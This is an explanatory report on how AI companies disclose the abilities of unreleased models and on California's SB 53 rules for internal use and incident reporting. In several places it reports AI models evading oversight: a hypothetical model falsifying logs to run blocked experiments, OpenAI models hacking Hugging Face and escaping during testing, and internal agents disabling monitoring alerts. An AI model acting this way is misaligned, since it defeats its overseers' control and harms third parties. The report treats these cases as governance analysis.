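Amodei compared his choice in 2022 to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. He told Perrigo that cautious companies lose customers to those that take risks. His answer then was to compete on safety. Anthropic promised not to release models above certain capability levels until it had adequate safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned Perrigo that such voluntary commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

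In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development if it lacked safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In terms of the race models, a close rival had made the leader less willing to wait.

By September, Amodei was arguing for coordination. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own, but the other two depend on competitors and governments. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. AI company employees also called for slower development in a letter that year.

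Releasing a new model shows the public how AI is progressing, but at present it may also bring the next model sooner. If companies had agreed on how fast to develop stronger models, they could release each one for people to learn from, and rivals could not respond by developing faster than agreed. The agreement would have to cover training and internal use as well as releases.

An agreement to pause would have to deal with companies that did not sign. If the leading companies stopped, open-weight developers, who are four months behind, would catch up in about four months at their current speed. They might take considerably longer if they have been relying on the leaders' releases for methods and outputs to copy. A pause would therefore be the first good test of how much those releases have been speeding them up.

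## Published results from models that are not released

Since late 2024, the leading AI companies have repeatedly shown what unreleased models can do without letting anyone else use them. In principle, this lets officials and the public learn how far internal models have come while giving rivals few outputs to copy. How much outsiders have actually learned has depended mostly on whether they could check the results without having the model.

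### The o3 preview

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 with results from ARC Prize, a nonprofit whose ARC-AGI test consists of coloured-grid puzzles that most people find easy. ARC Prize tested o3 on unpublished puzzles. The model scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o, released earlier that year, had scored 5%.

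Four months later, ARC Prize tested the released version of o3. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it failed to answer so many puzzles that ARC Prize could not give a reliable score. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and products and using less computing power at every setting. OpenAI had also trained the preview on some of the test's public practice puzzles.

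When OpenAI released o3 in April, the public did not get the model that the company had shown in December. The December scores were good evidence of what OpenAI could do internally if it spent enough, but not of what customers would get.

The second score had weaker backing. OpenAI said that o3 solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics questions. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. But OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and Epoch did not disclose this until the day of the announcement. Meyer (2025) covered the dispute in Fortune and quoted one critic as saying, "If they are not transparent, we should not take them seriously." When Epoch tested the released o3, it scored about 10%. The change of model, extra computing power or a different selection of problems could each explain the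 difference, but outsiders could not find out which because they never had access to the preview model.

### The mathematical olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI gave an experimental model the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad under competition conditions. The model solved five and scored 35 of 42 points, with three former medallists grading the proofs independently, according to The Decoder. The threshold for gold was 35. OpenAI arranged the grading itself, whereas the olympiad's own coordinators graded the work of Google DeepMind's model, which reached the same score. OpenAI put its model's proofs online, as Willison noted, so any competent mathematician could grade them again.

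Readers had to trust OpenAI about how the model produced the proofs. The company said the model used no tools and had no special training for the olympiad, but did not disclose its architecture, training data or cost. Members of the team told Scientific American that they had let the model think for hours, compared with minutes for earlier models, which suggests that the cost was high.

OpenAI held this model back for months and had no plans to release a similar one soon. Alexander Wei, who led the work, said that the forthcoming GPT-5 was unrelated to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. In a post that Willison reproduced, his colleague Noam Brown wrote that staff at such companies usually know where the frontier is "months before anyone else". This result, however, was so new that it surprised many researchers at OpenAI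 too, so the public learned of the advance in this one ability at almost the same time as most insiders.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, after a press leak had revealed Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a system card covering many of the model's abilities. Buck and Anders say outside researchers had some idea of what the model could do because of the card's test results, even though Anthropic did not plan to release the model.

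A hacking score is harder to check than a proof, because repeating the test requires access to the model. Anthropic addressed this by giving outside evaluators access. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own simulated attacks, and METR measured the length of tasks the model could complete. Readers still had to rely on Anthropic's staff for most of the other numbers in the card.

People can check some results of hacking research without using the model that produced them. If a model finds a flaw in a program, the program's maintainers can reproduce and repair it. In July, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects data, and spent $100,000 on tokens. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt that described the users as "not looking for low hanging fruit". A cryptographer can check the weaknesses the model found by working through the mathematics.

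### From ten results to 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's mathematical announcements in 2026 soon became too large for mathematicians to check by reading. At the start of August, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, "a selection of ten results" by an internal version of Astra. OpenAI estimated that the tokens for all the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at customer prices. Willison noticed that it had not said how many other problems it had tried without getting a solution. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that some mathematicians accused the company of research misconduct for failing to credit earlier work. OpenAI began giving customers access to Astra about a month after it published the results.

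On 8 September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the proof came from an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI had put the model to work a week earlier, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems.

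Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their unpublished ideas and about $15 million of computing power, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denies using their work. A correct proof would be weaker evidence of what the model can do alone if it depended on someone else's unpublished ideas. In November, mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully checked it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

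Later in September, OpenAI said the model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but did not name any. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes mathematicians' complaints about this. Mathematicians had nothing to check until 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

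OpenAI supplied formal proofs, which a computer can check, for only 127 of the solved problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading them, and some manuscripts are barely readable. A senior colleague of Information Age's writer said that one of them would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, all for results without formal proofs.

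OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent, and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised treating any claim about a single agent and prompt as "unverified" until people could use the model and repeat the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI says it is working towards a release but has given no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

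### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) observes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. But the volunteers and organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, certified Alpöge's result within a day.

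The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts had vetted it before the proof appeared.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that exact statement, not an easier one in similar words. Two independent tools compared them.
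4. The proof is valid. Lean's official checker and several others, written in different programming languages, all accepted it.

Lean's checker is a small program that applies fixed logical rules and has little in common with a language model, so using it to check a model's work is less circular than it may seem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the checker is also unlikely to recur in versions written in other programming languages.

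The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a report by Hong Kong's unwire.hk. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing does not mean that it had found a mistake. Nobody yet understands the whole proof, including Alpöge, who admits that he has not mastered the mathematics around it.

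The checks do not show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge says that he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Mills later reported that Alpöge had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that nothing Alpöge published would let a subscriber repeat the work with the version of Claude on sale.

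### What outsiders could check

The five cases differ in which part of the claim an outsider could test without the model.

| Result | Outsiders could check | They had to trust the company about | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | The ARC-AGI score, because ARC Prize ran the test | The FrontierMath score | April 2025, as a different model |
| Olympiad, July 2025 | The five proofs | Training, tools and cost | None planned for months |
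| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Some hacking and task-length results, from outside testers | Most other scores | June 2026, through a newer model with high-risk work blocked |
| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | 127 formal proofs, and the rest by slow reading | The procedure and the failures | No date |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | The whole proof | Claude's share of the work | No date |

A formal proof is the most reliable of these results because its validity does not depend on who produced it or why. A score describes how a particular model behaved under particular conditions, so an outsider who cannot recreate those conditions must trust whoever ran the test. Even a proof, however, is evidence of only one success, and to judge how capable the model is, an outsider also needs to know how often it fails.

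### How selection misleads

The company usually chooses the task, the number of attempts and when to announce the result. It can mislead people through these choices without publishing any false numbers.

Suppose a company trains a model that is exactly as good as its predecessor and compares the two on 20 benchmarks. Each comparison has a random error of about 3 points (one standard deviation). The gains and losses will roughly cancel out across all 20 benchmarks, but the largest gain will average 5.6 points, and there is a 97% chance that at least one benchmark will show a gain of more than 3 points. If the company publishes only its best result, readers will wrongly conclude that the new model is better.

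Selecting which proofs to publish does less damage, since a correct proof stays correct however many other attempts failed, but it hides the success rate. If the 372 groups of results in OpenAI's October release correspond to 372 of the 4,000 problems, the model solved about 9% of them, or 3% counting only those with formal proofs. Another company's model might solve half of 400 equally hard problems. That company would have only 200 solutions to announce, although its model would be far more likely to solve a new problem of the same difficulty.

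Repeated attempts at one task have a similar effect. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 10% figure matters more to an office that needs the task done correctly the first time, while the 65% figure matters more to a bank worried about hackers, because an attacker can keep trying.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If companies continue, AGMAI wants them to publish the model's name, the prompts, the time and cost, how they chose the problems, and how many comparable problems the model tried and failed to solve. These recommendations drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. AGMAI has nine unpaid members. It formed after OpenAI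 approached some of them about an advisory board and they decided to create an independent group instead.

OpenAI followed some of this advice in October. It gave the number of problems, the average computing power and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results. It did not name the model, publish the prompts or list the problems the model failed to solve. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell whether the failures were spread evenly across mathematics or whether the model could solve almost nothing in some branches.

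A company can avoid most of the selection problem by letting outsiders set the tasks and publishing every attempt. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. At least five were probably correct, and one that OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Ten problems is a small sample, and researchers sometimes prompted the model to refine its arguments. Even so, results on all ten are better evidence of how often the model succeeds than hundreds of successes published without the failures.

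### Is it just marketing?

More than 150 mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration in June 2026, which warns that AI companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities* quotes the declaration's complaint that companies announce results "on market timelines". Later announcements fit this description. Alpöge announced his proof the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, after asking Amodei whether he could, and OpenAI published its manuscripts while preparing for its own debut. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* calls mathematics "an unusual form of marketing" for both companies.

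Advertising can still be true, and outsiders can sometimes check it quickly. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Outsiders could show that the claim was wrong by comparing the supposed discoveries with the literature, just as anyone with enough computing power could check Alpöge's claim, which held up, by running his code.

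Checking a result addresses only part of the objection, because a company can still advertise a true result as evidence of broader ability. The declaration also warns against treating particular mathematical tasks as measures of general reasoning. A verified proof in number theory is little help in judging whether the same model could run a laboratory or design a weapon. Companies may also prefer to announce mathematical results because they are impressive and safe to publish, whereas a convincing demonstration of a new hacking method could help criminals.

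Even correct results may not reach the public. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's 722 manuscripts did not make the front pages because few people in the news business understood them. Futurism's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to "Believe the Hype" About AI* reports that the declaration advises policymakers to consult experts "rather than relying on press releases". An official would probably have needed an expert even to learn that the October results were important.

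### What a system card adds to a headline

A legislator could learn from the headlines about Mythos Preview that Anthropic had a model alarmingly good at breaking into computers. The system card also gives the date when staff began using an early version, which a headline about a test score does not. Outsiders know of Anthropic's six-week lead from that date.

The card also covers disappointing results, such as staff claims about the model's research that did not hold up. An official worried about AI that speeds up AI research should find this more useful than another record score. It also mentions evidence about research gains that Anthropic cannot publish, so a regulator knows what to request privately.

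The Riemann proof doesn't give officials comparable information. Alpöge's note and code don't show when Anthropic's staff first had the research version of Claude, how well it hacks, or which safeguards apply when they use it. The result is more certain than anything in the Mythos card, but less useful to someone deciding whether the model is dangerous.

A system card's weakness is that the company writes it, chooses most of the tests and decides what to include beyond what laws such as California's SB 53 require. An official should look first for tests that outsiders ran, then check which version of the model they tested, since the two versions of o3 scored more than 20 points apart on the same puzzles.

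## California's SB 53 and models used only inside a company

If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview for its own staff, California's AI law would not have required it to publish anything about the model. The law, Senate Bill 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), covers internal use mostly through confidential reports to a state agency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

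Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 follows their report. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

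### Which companies and models the law covers

The California Legislature's act *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the first training run. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train with that much computing, so some of its duties begin before the model is finished.

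Most duties concerning internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above that threshold. But a well-funded laboratory that kept all its models internal might have almost no revenue. It would then not have to send the state regular reports on internal use, however capable its models were. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, although the act's fines apply only to large developers.

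The computing threshold could also miss some strong models. It includes the computing used to train a model, but not the extra computing used when running it, which can also make it more capable. A company might also train a smaller model to imitate a large one, and the act doesn't specify whether the large model's training counts towards the smaller model's total. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions.

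### Why an internal model needs no public report

The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so a company's own staff can use a model for years without the company deploying it. Sharing a model primarily so that a third party can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count either. Assuming that Mythos Preview was above the computing threshold, Anthropic deployed it by giving it to selected organisations to protect their software, but not by letting METR test it.

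A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. A system card can serve as the report.

SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that is never deployed. For a released model, the report need not say when staff began using it. Without that date, readers cannot tell how long the company used the model before releasing it. Anthropic disclosed the date for Mythos Preview, although the act did not require it.

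### What the published framework says about internal use

Large developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how they manage catastrophic risks. Three of its ten required topics directly concern internal models:

- how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally";
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
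- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) connects the last of these with growing concern that advanced AI systems could evade the controls meant to govern them.

The framework describes procedures and doesn't have to name any model. A reader might learn that a company would assess a research agent before giving it to all staff, but not whether the company has such an agent.

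The act doesn't define "extensively". The term might cover a thousand employees asking a model for help with emails, or one small team running thousands of agents overnight. In practice, a company can define the term in its own framework, which the act then requires it to follow. The ambiguity affects only the review before wider use, because the other two topics apply to internal models however much staff use them.

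Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they materially change one, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These changes occasionally give outsiders a clue about a company's internal models. For example, a company that adds rules for agents running experiments without supervision may already have such agents or expect to have them soon.

### The confidential summaries

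SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. Developers must send it every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and give the Office in writing. The act doesn't define a reasonable schedule.

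SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a company can create a catastrophic risk without releasing the model. It excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

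The act doesn't specify what a summary must contain. A company doesn't have to name the model, say when staff began using it or give test scores, and one summary could cover several models. The Office might read that the risk from internal use is low and not realise that the company has a new model.

Quarterly summaries can also arrive after the public already knows about a model. If a company files every three months and starts using a new model at a random point between filings, there is only a 46% chance that it will file within the next 42 days, which was the lag before Mythos Preview's system card came out. For a lag of 2.5 months, the chance is 83%. If the company chose to file every six months, the chances would fall to 23% and 42%. Even these figures assume that the company assesses the model immediately and mentions it in its next summary.

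### Incident reports

All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. The act recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
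4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The fourth kind matters most for internal models because it can happen entirely within the company and without anyone being hurt. CalMatters omits it, describing the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise.

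If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police rather than the Office. Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can discover an incident late and still meet them.

The Office's reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it was associated with internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office does not have to review their reports as it must with those from developers.

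### Who can read the filings

Incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request documents from state agencies. The exemption also covers reports from employees, whom SB 53 protects in some circumstances. The Office must restrict access to reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know".

The Office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The clause that gives them this power neither expressly allows nor forbids sharing the internal-use summaries, so a state senator drafting an AI bill has no clear right to read one.

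From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The report doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries or even include the number of them. Few companies train models this large, so the Office may have to leave out many of the informative details of an incident to prevent readers from guessing whose model it was.

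According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), amendments to SB 53 removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and made summaries of those assessments confidential. Other amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

A large developer now faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to file a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. Cloutier and colleagues' estimate of Anthropic's added revenue works out to about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine alone is unlikely to deter a company of that size, though a public court case might.

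### A model finished in January and never released

Suppose a large developer finishes a frontier model in January 2026. Its staff use it for research from 12 January, and the company never gives anyone else access. On 1 September an engineer discovers that the model has been falsifying its activity logs to run experiments its overseers had blocked. The company concludes that this materially increases catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident.

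| Recipient | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The company's general framework, which need not mention the model | Already online; any material change within 30 days |
| Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | By about April on a quarterly schedule, or later if the company has chosen another |
| Office of Emergency Services | A report of the September incident, marked as associated with internal use | By 16 September |
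| Federal government | The incident report, if the Office or the Attorney General decides to pass it on | No deadline |
| Legislature and governor | An anonymous entry in the annual report on incidents | From January 2027 |
| A journalist | Whatever the public has; the Office can refuse a request for the filings | The same dates as the public |

If the engineer had found nothing, the annual report would contain nothing about the model. The Legislature could finish its 2026 session without learning from any official document that the model existed.

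The federal government might learn of the incident sooner if it threatened lives, because the company would then have to alert an authority, possibly a federal one, within 24 hours. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the company had built the model for an intelligence agency under a contract that forbade disclosure, California might receive less information than the table indicates.

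### Risk assessments and the awareness gap

An honest summary can leave officials with a poor idea of what AI can do, because it covers risk rather than capability. An internal model that could do most of an accountant's job might pose no catastrophic risk under the act's definition, but a legislator working on unemployment insurance would want to know about it. Safeguards can also lower the assessed risk. If a company keeps an excellent hacking model on isolated machines under close supervision, it can truthfully report a low risk. An official who infers from the report that the model is weak will be worse informed than before.

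Officials also have no routine way to check what they receive. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the law for having "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaving enforcement to press reports, insider tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute supports this reading, since it directs the Office to receive summaries but gives it no power to inspect a company or demand the full assessment behind a summary.

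*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, views the design more favourably. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report acknowledges that California still needs to get better at evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors now work at organisations affected by the law. One is at the Office of Emergency Services, another is at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

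Part of the secrecy is easy to justify. A useful assessment of internal risk might describe how a model could get past the company's monitoring, or which systems thieves would have to enter to steal its weights, and publishing that would help attackers. The Legislature limited public access for this reason, finding that releasing the filings could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and a company that expects competitors to read its summary will probably make it vaguer.

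These reasons apply less well to basic facts. Knowing that staff started using a model in January doesn't enable anyone to steal it. Knowing that the model exists might make rivals work faster, as the rumour about Claude seems to have done in 2022, but the act already lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish. Legislators could have taken the same approach to internal models, with a short public notice and a confidential annex, but they chose to keep the summaries entirely confidential.

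Supporters can also point out that SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it should also cover the summaries sent to the Office. A company would take a legal risk if it told the Office an internal model was harmless when its own tests showed otherwise. Before 2026, it could have stayed silent without taking that risk. Employees who know about the tests could report the false statement.

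But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and it doesn't require a company to disclose anything about a model's capabilities. It will probably discourage lying more than selective optimism, and its effect depends on how likely people outside the company are to see the underlying evidence.

The broader defence is that lawmakers should not write detailed rules for a technology they don't yet understand. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the act for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a decent argument against telling companies how to train their models, but a weaker one for confidentiality,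 because a government that intends to regulate demonstrated risks needs someone to show it evidence of them.

A flexible schedule also has an advantage, because a company could file whenever it starts using a much stronger model. That would be more informative than a quarterly form that repeats the last one. The act allows this, but it also allows intervals longer than a quarter. At the recent pace, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by a factor of about 1.7 in a quarter and 2.8 in six months.

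### The first year

Confidentiality makes the law's first year hard to judge. The act does not require anyone to tell the public how many summaries the Office received in 2026, which companies sent them or what schedules they chose. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

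The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models exposed a possible gap in SB 53's incident rules. OpenAI may well have had no duty under the law to report the attack, even though it was one of the year's most alarming AI incidents. At least one of the two models involved was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so this was the kind of danger the internal-use provisions were meant to address. But nobody reported deaths or injuries, and nothing public suggests damage near $1 billion, so the remaining basis for a duty to report is the category for models that deceive their developer. The models escaped during testing, and lawyers could argue over whether the test was meant to elicit deception and whether the attack demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk.

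In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had by then disclosed the attack and promised better monitoring, so the amendment would have required its competitors to do what it had already promised. The request was still a useful admission that the law neglected the period before release.

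A disclosure in October looks closer to the deception category. OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If OpenAI judged that this was deceptive and materially increased catastrophic risk, it had 15 days to tell the Office. The public learned of the problem because OpenAI chose to publish it, and the act gives people no way to find out whether the company also filed a report.

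The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has used older, broader laws. He opened an investigation into the attack in September and sent OpenAI a subpoena at the end of the month. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes his statement that companies have a responsibility to prevent cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service". He sued on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the suit alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

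Press accounts of the suit don't mention a claim under SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case because unfair competition law also covers unlawful practices. OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control. If a court counted each as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would come to little more than $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. No court has ruled on the allegations.

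The public learned from Bonta's complaint that OpenAI had told his office, during its investigation, of more than 80 losses of control in internal testing. The figure is OpenAI's own count and does not mean 80 confirmed attacks. Bonta says he still doesn't have the full picture. According to a second-hand report in The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint describes OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times.

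Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told Myrow that discovery, the stage at which each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence, could produce "a fuller accounting" of what happened. A settlement could prevent that. A lawsuit also covers past events, so it is a poor substitute for regular reports on what companies have now.

### Repairs under discussion

Newsom signed two more bills in September. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither seems to require AI companies to hire an auditor, since Newsom's expert panel was still recommending mandatory audits in November.

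The panel published its proposals on 18 November, two days after the lawsuit. It wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, report a wider range of incidents, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). It also wants independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", in the words of Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Finally, it wants the state to have the power to limit AI systems that design their own successors.

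Officials would learn more about AI progress from figures on how companies use their computing power than from most of what SB 53 collects now. If a company moved half of its computing from serving customers to automated research, officials could see that it was investing heavily in internal models, even without test scores. Testing models during training would include those that companies never deploy.

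None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office soon, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". The Legislature could take up new bills starting 7 December.

### Federal attempts to override state law

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, to establish a single national AI policy and discourage state rules. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to pass no AI safety law while telling states to do the same, Broadband Breakfast reported. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the federal government has "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53 anyway.

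An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026. The act does not apply to the extent that a valid federal law pre-empts it, or takes precedence over it. Congress could pass such a law, or a court could find that the act conflicts with existing federal law.

SB 53 might also become the model for a federal law. Wiener has said that it would make a good national standard, and voters have since elected him to Congress, where he promises to introduce AI safety legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed using SB 53 as a federal model, partly because it lacks verification, and quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

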